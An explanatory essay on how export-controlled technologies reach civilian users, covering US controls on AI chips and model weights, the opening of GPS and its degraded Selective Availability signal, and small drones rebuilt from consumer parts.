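# How export-controlled AI models and computing power reach civilian users

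## What is controlled, and what counts as reaching a civilian user

Export controls are laws by which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and which foreigners may have them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to artificial intelligence, first to the chips that AI systems run on and later, largely on paper, to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them. BIS says it is concerned about foreign armies, intelligence services and weapons programmes. But firms, university laboratories, hobbyists and criminals want the same technology, and how they get it depends a good deal on what the government has tried to restrict, since someone has to carry a chip across a border, while a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

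### Models, weights and chips

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of arithmetic operations. Engineers design the arrangement of those operations (the architecture) and write it as ordinary code. The model produces nonsense until developers train it by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs.

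Most of a model's value is in its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, explains that architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while the weights of an advanced model take thousands of advanced chips and several months or more to produce. Anyone who has the weights can run the model (a process called inference) on their own machines, and can more easily remove the safeguards that make it refuse to help with, say, a chemical weapon. Someone who uses the same model through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, gets only answers, while the weights stay on the provider's computers.

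Training and inference both come down to multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, an enormous number of times. AI chips, most of them descendants of the graphics processing unit (GPU), do this many times in parallel. US law grades them by total processing performance, or TPP. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

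A chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it works on, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the strictest category, as does a score as low as 1,600 if the chip's performance density is high enough.

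### How an export licence works

An exporter first has to determine how the item is legally classified. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most strictly controlled AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS, which will either name the entry or declare the item "EAR99", meaning that it falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but matches no entry on the list.

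Next the exporter checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If the combination calls for a licence, the exporter applies for one unless a standing exception covers the export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then reviews the application under a policy it has already announced. That policy often matters more than the licence requirement itself, which is close to a ban when BIS presumes denial and closer to a paperwork requirement when it presumes approval. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

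The definition of "export" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. An engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague at the next desk has legally exported it to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US jurisdiction also extends to some foreign products made with American technology, so a chip from a foreign factory can fall under the EAR if the factory relied on listed US software or equipment.

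BIS can also impose a licence requirement without changing the list. It can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction and binds only that company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a recent provision of this sort, under which BIS may notify companies, individually or by amending the regulations, that they need a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations.

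### Four things a government can try to restrict

To restrict AI, a government has to restrict something specific, which can be a physical good, a file, a service or a capability. Civilian users reach each of these by different routes.

| Target | What the user ends up with | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical good | The chip, or a server containing it | Licensed sale, resale, smuggling |
| File | A copy of the weights | Leak or theft, open release |
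| Service | Answers from a hosted model, or time on somebody else's chips | Hosted access, rented compute |
| Capability | The power to do the task, by whatever means | Distillation, independent development, and every route above |

Export law developed around goods and extends fairly easily to files, which can cross a border, but it fits services badly. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because, in words quoted by WilmerHale, the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A customer in Shanghai who rented chips in Malaysia received the results of a computation but no chip. BIS did not abandon that position for large users of AI chips until November 2026. For hosted models, BIS placed no new restriction on applications and APIs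 in the AI Diffusion Rule, and presented continued access to them as a benefit of the scheme.

Governments mainly care about capability. BIS, for example, is concerned with what a foreign laboratory could do with a model's weights, rather than with possession itself. But a second model can learn some of the same skills from the first model's answers (distillation), and a rival can train its own model from scratch, both without transferring the restricted file. A control on chips or weights therefore relies on the assumption that capability moves with the controlled object.

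### Who counts as a civilian

A civilian user is anyone outside the armed forces and intelligence services, including firms, universities, private individuals and criminals. American law has no exact equivalent. The closest category is the "private sector end user" in the rule text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). It covers an individual who is not acting for any foreign government, or a commercial firm that no foreign government owns outright or controls. This excludes a foreign state university, which is neither an individual nor a commercial firm, but includes a fraudster who works for no government.

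A private Chinese AI company that sells a chatbot to the public may also have army contracts, and may use the same model for both. US chip rules mostly do not separate civilian users from military ones. They depend instead on where a company is headquartered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the rules cover a company operating outside China if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau, or another country in Country Group D:5, which lists countries under a US arms embargo. The Singapore office of a Chinese online shop is therefore treated the same way as the AI company with army contracts. This test is crude, but there is a case for it, because a model trained for shoppers can later be put to military use without any further shipment.

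Where the rules cover military connections, they define them broadly. To win approved status under the AI Diffusion Rule, a data-centre operator had to be free of ties to military end users, and the text in AGORA counts research agreements and joint activities as ties. Separately, a supplier may need a licence for chips going to any party if it knows that the recipient will use them to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). That test depends on use, which is closer to the real concern but much harder for a supplier to see.

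Security researchers pose a different problem. They look for flaws in software so that its makers can repair them, but until they find one, their work is the same as an attacker's. In a single document, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named offensive cyber operations among the dangers that justified controlling advanced models, and named small independent groups working on defences against cyberattacks among those who benefit from leaving open-weight models uncontrolled. Both points are sound, but no property of the model separates defenders from attackers. A foreign researcher at an American laboratory also raises the question of whether a deemed-export licence is needed. For weights, BIS waived that requirement for people whose employer had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories.

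Criminal groups are civilian by definition, but they are still among the people restrictions are supposed to stop. They are not registered companies and will not apply for licences. Export controls work largely by making sellers check who the buyer is, so they affect such groups only where there is a seller who checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a terrorist organisation, which could permanently have an advanced model's full abilities if it obtained the weights. An extortion gang that obtained them would have the same abilities.

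Restricted technology sometimes reaches civilians through evasion, but it can also reach them because the government has lifted the restriction or never meant to exclude them. Civilian access therefore does not in itself mean that controls have failed.

### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first chip controls on 7 October 2022, requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain chip-making equipment to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the aim of holding back China's military modernisation and surveillance. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds, added more destinations, and introduced the headquarters test. Just before the November 2026 changes, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement for advanced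 GPUs covered about 40 countries, plus companies anywhere with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, extended the chip licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. Buyers based in the 18 allied countries and territories could buy unlimited chips. Most other countries got an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated to about 50,000 advanced GPUs. Approved data-centre operators had separate, larger allowances. The existing near-ban for China and the other embargoed countries remained.

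The rule created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability but acknowledged that better measures might emerge. The regulation explains how to count operations. For a simple, densely connected model, each piece of training data requires about six operations per weight, two on the way forward through the model and four on the way back, so training a model with N weights on D pieces of data takes roughly 6ND operations. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion pieces of data. BIS considered a lower threshold pointless because smaller models were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones.

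Above the threshold, exporters faced a presumption of denial for most destinations, with an exception for companies that were based in the allied countries and stored the weights securely. BIS was stricter about weights than about chips because a single diversion could be irreversible. It wrote that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

It was also meant to cover distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. A small model trained mainly on data from a large closed model would therefore have the large model's operations added to its own and fall under the same entry.

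None of this applied to published models. Under the EAR, technology counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek qualify automatically. BIS left them uncontrolled because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. In support, BIS cited a July 2024 report in which NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, studied the same question for models whose weights the public can download.

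Besides open models, BIS excluded closed models trained with less compute than it would take, using the best published methods, to match the strongest open model. The reasoning was that nobody would need to steal a model if they could download one as capable. But under that wording, the compute threshold would have risen with every stronger open release, whoever made it, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed some American closed models from the licence requirement by releasing a stronger open model. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that the exemptions made the weight control largely symbolic. That seems too harsh, since the rule was aimed at the theft of models with no open equivalent, but the paper is right about the limits of the control.

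The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump reports that the department's enforcement staff had been told not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, and companies had to decide how much of it to follow, which the law firm Pillsbury described as making "risk-based decisions". In June 2026, while the rule's ECCN 4E091 remained on the books but unenforced, a separate directive restricted two named models, Fable and Mythos, for eighteen days. BIS withdrew the rule, including ECCN 4E091, in the regulation on remote access to chips that it released on 16 November 2026. The withdrawal took effect on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

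## Satellite navigation: a military signal opened by its owner

A restricted technology reaches civilian users most directly when its owner lets them use it, in full or in a reduced form. The Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US Department of Defense built for its own forces, is a well-documented case. It is also an unusual one, because the department deliberately degraded the public signal for most of the 1990s.

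### How a receiver finds its position

GPS consists of about two dozen satellites, each of which carries very accurate clocks and broadcasts a coded radio signal along with data about its orbit. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study that the research organisation RAND produced for the White House, explains how a receiver measures its distance from a satellite. The receiver generates the same code as the satellite and shifts its copy in time until it matches the received signal. The shift is the signal's travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance.

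Three such distances would in theory fix a point in space. But the cheap clock in a receiver never quite agrees with the clocks in orbit, and a disagreement of one millionth of a second puts every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite and treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i, at a known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), it has the equation

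measured distance = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + c × b

where (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for x, y, z and b.

A GPS receiver picks up signals from the satellites and sends nothing back. McLaughlin (1997) points out in *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*, a paper for a US Air Force staff college, that any number of people can therefore use the system at once without overloading it. The satellites cost billions of dollars, but an extra user adds nothing to that cost.

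### Two signals, one of them degraded

Each satellite broadcasts two codes. The civilian one, called Coarse Acquisition or C/A, is 1,023 bits long and repeats a thousand times a second, so a receiver can lock on to it quickly. The military P-code is about six trillion bits long and takes a week to transmit. It occupies ten times the bandwidth, which makes it more accurate and harder to jam. The military has encrypted it since January 1994, so only receivers with the right deciphering chip can use it.

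The designers expected the civilian code to be accurate to no better than 100 metres. When they tested cheap receivers in the 1970s, the error was 20 to 30 metres, according to Pace and colleagues, much closer to military performance than planned. The Pentagon responded with Selective Availability (SA), which it first switched on in March 1990.

SA made each satellite's clock vary slightly and falsified the orbit data that the satellite broadcast, so receivers calculated their positions from wrong distances. Military receivers had a security module that removed both errors, while all others were accurate only to within 100 metres horizontally 95 per cent of the time. Small clock errors were enough to cause this, because light travels 100 metres in a third of a microsecond.

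### Flight 007 and the origin of civilian GPS

In September 1983 Soviet fighters shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On 16 September the White House (1983) offered civilian aircraft the use of GPS once the system became operational, which it expected to happen in 1988. Many books and articles have since described this as the moment President Reagan opened a closed military system to the world.

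Documents show that the Pentagon planned for civilian use of GPS years before Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was shot down in 1983. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the April 1973 memo that founded the programme, in which the deputy defence secretary asked designers to consider civilian needs. It also quotes a 1974 management plan that describes the C/A code as an unencrypted signal for both military and civilian users. McLaughlin found an April 1981 Federal Register notice in which the Pentagon promised the signal to civilians worldwide, at a projected accuracy of 200 metres. Civilian receivers were on sale at least a year before the aircraft was lost, according to GPS Declassified's *Richard Debunks GPS Myth on History Rage Podcast*. The US Navy had already opened Transit, its earlier satellite navigation system, to civilians in 1967, and by 1983 only about 800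 of Transit's 39,000 users were military.

Reagan's statement added a president's public commitment to civilian GPS, but it did not make the service available sooner. The Pentagon declared the system ready for civilian use in December 1993, five years after the date the White House had given, partly because the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had delayed satellite launches for two years. Later administrations extended the commitment. In 1991 the United States offered the civilian signal free to every country for at least ten years, and in 1992 it promised six years' notice before any withdrawal.

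### Soldiers with civilian receivers

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, less than five months after SA was switched on, the US military had very few military receivers. It bought about 10,000 civilian ones from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems. Pace and colleagues report that close to 90 per cent of the receivers used in the war were commercial. SA would have given American soldiers inaccurate positions too, so the Pentagon switched it off until July 1991. It did the same during the 1994 operation in Haiti.

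McLaughlin asks why, if SA protected American forces, it was turned off just when they were in the field. He answers that planners thought neither opponent could use GPS against them. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the decision also implies that the Pentagon had come to depend on the signal it was degrading.

The military had also gained from the civilian market. The first commercial receiver cost $150,000 and took two people to carry. Ten years later a handheld one sold for under $150. In 1975 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, estimated the likely average price of a military receiver at $25,000. In 1993 the Pentagon bought nearly 14,000 of them for about $1,565 each. McLaughlin credits much of the saving to civilian sales. Some of it would have come anyway, since the institute had already predicted in 1975 that microelectronics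 would bring the price down to $7,000 if the military bought enough units. But by the mid-1990s civilian receivers outnumbered military ones by ten to one, and a market of that size paid for a lot of engineering.

### How civilians undid the degradation

Anyone with a second receiver and a radio link could defeat SA using differential correction, also called differential GPS. An operator places a receiver at a precisely surveyed point and calculates how far away each satellite should be. If the calculated distance to one satellite is 21,000,000 metres and the receiver measures 21,000,070, the operator broadcasts a correction of minus 70 metres for that satellite. Every suitably equipped receiver in the area then subtracts 70 metres from its own measurement before calculating its position.

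This works because the false time comes from the satellite, so all nearby receivers have the same error at the same moment. The operator doesn't need a secret key or any knowledge of how SA generates its errors. The correction also removes most of the error from atmospheric delay, which is unrelated to SA, so a corrected civilian receiver could outperform an uncorrected military one.

A correction becomes less accurate farther from the station, because the error from false orbit data varies from place to place, and the simplest systems work within 100 to 200 kilometres. The station also has to send corrections often enough to keep up with drift in the satellite clocks. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by the research arm of the US National Academies, calculated that with SA off, an update every 22 minutes would hold the clock part of the error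 to 20 centimetres. With SA on, stations had to transmit far more often, which was inconvenient but feasible.

Estimates of the civilian signal's accuracy without SA varied. A joint task force of the defence and transport departments forecast 54 metres in 1993, the National Research Council estimated 30 metres or better, and the government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* later gave 20 metres. McLaughlin cites a trade magazine that reported errors of about 10 metres while SA was off for Haiti.

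| Receiver | Horizontal error, about 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| Civilian, SA on | 100 m |
| Civilian, SA off | 20 to 30 m in most official figures, about 10 m in the Haiti report |
| Military, encrypted signal | 21 m (specification) |
| Civilian with differential correction, SA on | 3 to 14 m in most published results, near 1 m in the best systems |

Surveyors were using differential methods in the 1980s, before SA was in use, to cope with the small number of satellites then in orbit. By the mid-1990s companies were selling corrections by subscription. John E. Chance and Associates ran ten stations in the United States, relayed its corrections through a commercial satellite and advertised an accuracy of about 40 centimetres. Another government department was also paying to remove the error that the military was adding. The US Coast Guard declared its free differential service for harbours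 operational in January 1996, and the Federal Aviation Administration was planning one for aircraft.

The Pentagon defended SA on the grounds that an enemy would find it easier to use the plain civilian signal than to set up differential stations, and that American forces could jam or destroy any stations that did appear. A National Research Council committee disagreed. A station was small and cheap, took less than an hour to install, and could be hidden by transmitting in short, low-power bursts. An enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could do this too. The committee concluded that reliance on SA was a strategy that "will ultimately fail". Pace and colleagues were more cautious and advised keeping SA as a military option until the Pentagon had demonstrated other ways of denying the signal, but they too thought that developments were weakening the case for leaving it on in peacetime.

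### Switching it off

Congress pushed to end Selective Availability (SA) before the White House did. A provision in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, as reproduced by UNOLS, barred the Pentagon from using SA after 1 May 1996 unless it gave Congress a plan that included other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996 President Clinton announced that the United States intended to end SA within a decade, with yearly reviews starting in 2000.

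As a result of the first review, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that Selective Availability would stop at midnight on 1 May and that civilians would get positions up to ten times more accurate. He said that threat assessments had found the change would have minimal effect on national security, and that the military had shown it could deny GPS signals within a chosen region. By then GPS had more than four million users and a market worth $8 billion a year, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000).

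Regional denial mostly means jamming, which is easy because the signals are faint when they arrive. McLaughlin describes an engineer who showed a conference two home-made jammers not much bigger than a cigarette packet and claimed that they could block every civilian receiver within ten miles. Differential correction can overcome SA but not jamming, which blocks the signal that the correction depends on. However, jamming is cruder than SA because civilians in the area lose navigation altogether.

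### Limits on exported receivers

The government could also restrict the receivers. Until 1991 an American manufacturer needed an individual licence to export most GPS equipment. On 1 September that year the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for ordinary civilian receivers but kept strict controls on military receivers, encryption devices and certain anti-jamming antennas. Pace and colleagues report that the share of GPS products shipped without an individual licence then rose to 80 per cent.

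Receivers that work at very high speeds remained under export control. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries, restricts equipment that can handle the speeds and accelerations of a ballistic missile. In the 1990s the restriction covered receivers that could operate above both 515 metres per second (1,000 knots) and 18 kilometres in altitude, far faster and higher than any ordinary airliner flies. Manufacturers usually complied by programming the receiver to stop reporting its position past those limits.

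This was a weak barrier, because the civilian code is public and a country that builds its own receivers can leave the cut-off out. McLaughlin lists Indian and South African firms that were already making receivers with their governments or armies. The cut-off also mainly restricted ballistic missiles, which gain little from GPS. Pace and colleagues calculated that GPS would make a Scud or a North Korean No Dong 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, but that this would have no appreciable military effect because such missiles miss mainly for other reasons. Cruise missiles gain a great deal, since their onboard guidance drifts further off course the longer they fly and GPS corrects the drift. But most cruise missiles fly low and below the speed of sound, well inside the limits, as do the drones that now carry the same kind of receiver.

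### Rival constellations

The Soviet Union, and then Russia, built a similar system called GLONASS, which had 19 working satellites by April 1995 and no equivalent of SA. Its civilian signal was somewhat more accurate than the degraded American one. Degrading a signal denies accuracy only to people who cannot get it elsewhere, and the American manufacturer Magnavox was already building receivers that used both systems. McLaughlin still thought GLONASS was a weak second choice because GPS was more reliable.

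American advisers worried more about the prospect of new rival systems. Lopez, reporting in *Flight International* on a 1995 study for Congress, quotes its finding that Selective Availability (SA) sustained foreign doubts about America's commitment to GPS as a global utility. The National Research Council hoped that ending SA might forestall rivals. The May 2000 announcement that SA was ending was plainly aimed at Europe. Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* reports that the head of NASA flew to a conference in Scotland to deliver it.

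Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou even though GPS stayed free and reliable, and both newer systems now offer open signals worldwide. Pace and colleagues had thought a true competitor unlikely under those conditions. But they had also recorded the concern that other governments disliked depending on a system controlled by the US military, which better explains what happened. As a result, the United States would now achieve little by degrading GPS worldwide, since many receivers can use the other constellations.

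### What the owner kept

Releasing a signal resembles releasing a file in that serving another user costs the owner nothing, but a GPS user has to keep receiving the signal. According to the government's *Data From the First Week*, monitoring stations around the world recorded the end of Selective Availability (SA) on 2 May 2000 within a minute or two of each other. Their position readings became more accurate because of a change in the satellites, and the Pentagon could have made them worse again just as quickly. A company that hosts an AI model keeps similar control over it, but nobody has that control over a model file that strangers have already copied.

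Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate degradation of the public signal, still gave the Pentagon only limited control over civilian accuracy. The Pentagon never released its encrypted code, but civilians surpassed the accuracy specified for that code by combining the public signal with their own equipment. Turning SA on also became harder as more people relied on the system. Defence officials had foreseen this and had argued for leaving SA on in peacetime, because no president would find it easy to degrade a signal that airlines and shipping had come to depend on.

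After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the US government publicly promised that civilian GPS would remain available and accurate. In 2007 an advisory board led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger warned that plans to build Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal, into the next generation of satellites were causing mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. The official page *Selective Availability* says the government decided that September to buy the new satellites without it.

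## Drones: military capability rebuilt from consumer parts

The US Department of Defense gave civilians satellite navigation by broadcasting it, but hobbyists and companies built small drones themselves from parts already on sale. They could then send a camera or a bomb to a chosen point with nobody aboard, which previously almost only armies could do. This route is reconstruction, in which someone builds a capability from uncontrolled parts and no restricted item changes hands. It doesn't require the owner's consent, as release does, or require someone to take the restricted item or a copy of it, as leakage does.

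Governments have few ways to stop people from rebuilding a military capability from consumer parts. They would have to restrict the parts, most of which go into phones, toys and other ordinary goods. By contrast, the Pentagon could use the satellites to make GPS less accurate for all civilians, and investigators can look for the source of a leak.

### What a small drone needs

Most small drones are quadcopters, with four propellers that each have their own electric motor. The aircraft tilts and turns by running some motors faster than others. It has no natural stability, so a small computer has to correct its balance hundreds of times a second. Gyroscopes measure how fast it is rotating, and accelerometers, which sense gravity, help to show which way is down. Flight-control software compares the measured angle with the desired one and calculates a correction, usually with a rule of this form:

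correction = P × e + I × (sum of e over time) + D × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the gap between the desired and the measured angle, and P, I and D are constants the builder tunes. The first term pushes back harder the further the drone has tipped. The second cancels a small, persistent error, caused for instance by an off-centre battery. The third slows the movement as the drone nears the desired angle, so it does not swing past.

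Electronic speed controllers then adjust the current to each motor. To fly a route, the software runs another loop on top of this one. It takes the drone's position from a satellite receiver, compares it with the next point on the route, and sets the angle needed to fly there. A radio link carries the pilot's commands up and the video down.

| Part | Market that made it cheap |
|---|---|
| Motion sensors and processor | Smartphones |
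| Satellite receiver | Civilian navigation, then smartphones |
| Battery | Phones and laptops, then model aircraft |
| Motors and speed controllers | Model aircraft |
| Radio | Model aircraft and Wi-Fi |
| Flight-control software | None: volunteers and universities gave it away |

The motion sensors mattered most, because mechanical gyroscopes were heavy and expensive. Phone makers bought hundreds of millions of tiny sensors on silicon chips so that phones could detect which way up they were being held. Discover's *Will Amateur-Controlled Drones Take Over the Skies?* quotes Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, who argued that phones and drones used the same sensors, optics, batteries and processors, so every improvement in phones also improved drones.

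### Open-source autopilots and DJI

Anderson had a stake in the argument. In 2007 he and his children built an autopilot from a Lego robotics kit. That May, according to ArduPilot's own history, he started DIY Drones, a website where amateurs swapped designs. He later joked to an audience that the family had managed to "weaponize Lego", the Linux Foundation reported.

The site's best-known product was ArduPilot, an autopilot based on Arduino, a cheap circuit board for hobbyists. Mellis (2008), in *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects*, described it as a $110 system, GPS included, that its makers billed as the world's cheapest autopilot. Anderson's partner Jordi Muñoz released the first finished board in May 2009, and one early batch sold out in seven minutes. The board cost $24.95, according to DIY Drones' *ArduPilot (Legacy) main page*. A buyer also needed a GPS module ($60)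 and, for most aircraft, a stabilisation unit ($70), at the prices in Make's *ArduPilot*, for a total of about $155.

The designers published the circuit diagrams and the code, so anyone could make the board or improve the software. By February 2010 volunteers had rewritten the program from scratch, and it could make the aircraft circle a point, hold a course and return home if the radio signal failed.

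A second project began at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. After nine months of work, Lorenz Meier's student team, Pixhawk, won the indoor autonomy category of a European competition for miniature aircraft in 2009 with a flight controller it had designed. The team then released its software, according to Auterion, the company Meier later co-founded. Other autopilots, including ArduPilot, adopted the team's MAVLink protocol, a shared format for messages between a drone and its ground station. Anderson and Muñoz's company, 3D Robotics, eventually began working with Meier. Their collaboration led to the Dronecode foundation, and in an article for it, Anderson counted more than 100,000 users. Robohub reported that DIY Drones was by then selling a $129 autopilot for every common type of plane and helicopter, with functions such as following a moving person.

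Buyers still had to know how to solder and tune these autopilots. DJI, which Frank Wang founded in Shenzhen in 2006, removed that requirement in January 2013, when it began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly quadcopter, for just under $700. The company now makes more than 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones, according to an estimate in The Business Times' *Trump puts tariffs of up to 100% on foreign-made drones*.

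### How much the military contributed

GPS is evidence that the military contributed to cheap drones, which without it could hold themselves level but could not find their way. Military researchers also paid for early work on robots and small sensors. At the event that Robohub covered, Marc Raibert, founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said that military-grade technology was reaching robotics at toy prices, subsidized by both smartphone buyers and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In an interview for Should This Exist?'s *When your invention becomes a weapon*, Anderson described his site as putting "DIY" in front of a military technology.

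The case for consumer electronics rests on price and timing. Armies had flown unmanned aircraft for decades without making them affordable, while amateurs built affordable ones from phone components within a few years of the first iPhone. Nobody in this debate has used an accounting of costs to separate the military and consumer contributions, and Anderson, the most quoted source, sold drones. But his account is compatible with that of Raibert, who came from the opposite end of the industry. Military funding probably made several of the parts possible, and consumer spending then brought down their price. The drop in price mattered more for export control, because by the time hobbyists assembled the parts there was nothing left to license.

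### A threshold written for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that began in 1987 and now has 35 members, aims to limit the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Wilson and Swope (2025) note in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that its founding purpose excludes manned aircraft. Unmanned aircraft therefore fell under the same guidelines as missiles.

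The strictest tier, Category I, covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. That payload is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of Category I systems. Category II covers less capable systems, which members review case by case. US rules apply missile controls to any drone that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever its payload, and to drones with spraying tanks larger than 20 litres.

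A Phantom flew a kilometre or so from its pilot and carried a small camera, so it fell far below both tiers. Much larger aircraft also fell below the payload threshold. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, a successful military export, carries about 150 kilograms. The Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities from hundreds of kilometres away, weighs about 200 kilograms in total. The governments that created the regime were worried about a single weapon that could destroy a city, and their payload test did not address large numbers of small, accurate weapons.

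The threshold did restrict large American drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 kilometres per hour, a speed that separates propeller-driven drones from most cruise missiles. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports the way it reviews fighter jet exports. Reuters (2025) reported that the change would open sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

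The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that an American official told Reuters the United States had been ceding the market to Turkey and China. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the 2025 change modest and argues for deeper reform because spreading American drones and missiles to allies now helps security. That argument concerns large aircraft sold between governments and has little bearing on small drones, which had already spread without anyone's permission.

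### Export rules catch up with the shops

A separate set of US rules covered some small drones. Until January 2026, exporters needed a licence to send almost any country a drone that could fly out of the pilot's sight for an hour, or for 30 minutes if it could also cope with gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the rule for drones that could fly for 30 to 60 minutes, and conceded in the Federal Register (2026) that "capabilities that once provided a military advantage have become increasingly available to consumers".

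In August 2026 BIS raised the drone endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours and dropped the wind test. In its reasoning, BIS admitted that a control had failed because people could rebuild the capability it restricted. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) summarises BIS as saying that universities openly teach the knowledge behind drones that fly for an hour or more, that open-source communities share it, and that the old controls burdened American firms without stopping anyone.

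BIS still restricts some sales of these drones. The new rule extends restrictions on military customers in China, Venezuela and several other countries to some drones that were previously on no list, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For ordinary models, BIS has largely shifted from controlling the aircraft to controlling who can buy it. That can work when a company sells the drone and can check its buyers, but not when the design is on a public website.

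### From the shops back to the battlefield

Islamic State, the jihadist group that held parts of Iraq and Syria, showed early what a force without an aircraft industry could do with drones. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for a research centre at the US military academy, dates the group's first drone killing to October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By January 2017 the group was publishing video of modified quadcopters dropping small munitions with fair accuracy. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said later that year that 70 drones had flown in one 24-hour period during the battle for Mosul and had nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

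Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017 despite its drones. Russia and Ukraine have since used the same kind of technology on a far larger scale. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Many were FPV (first-person view) drones, racing quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target.

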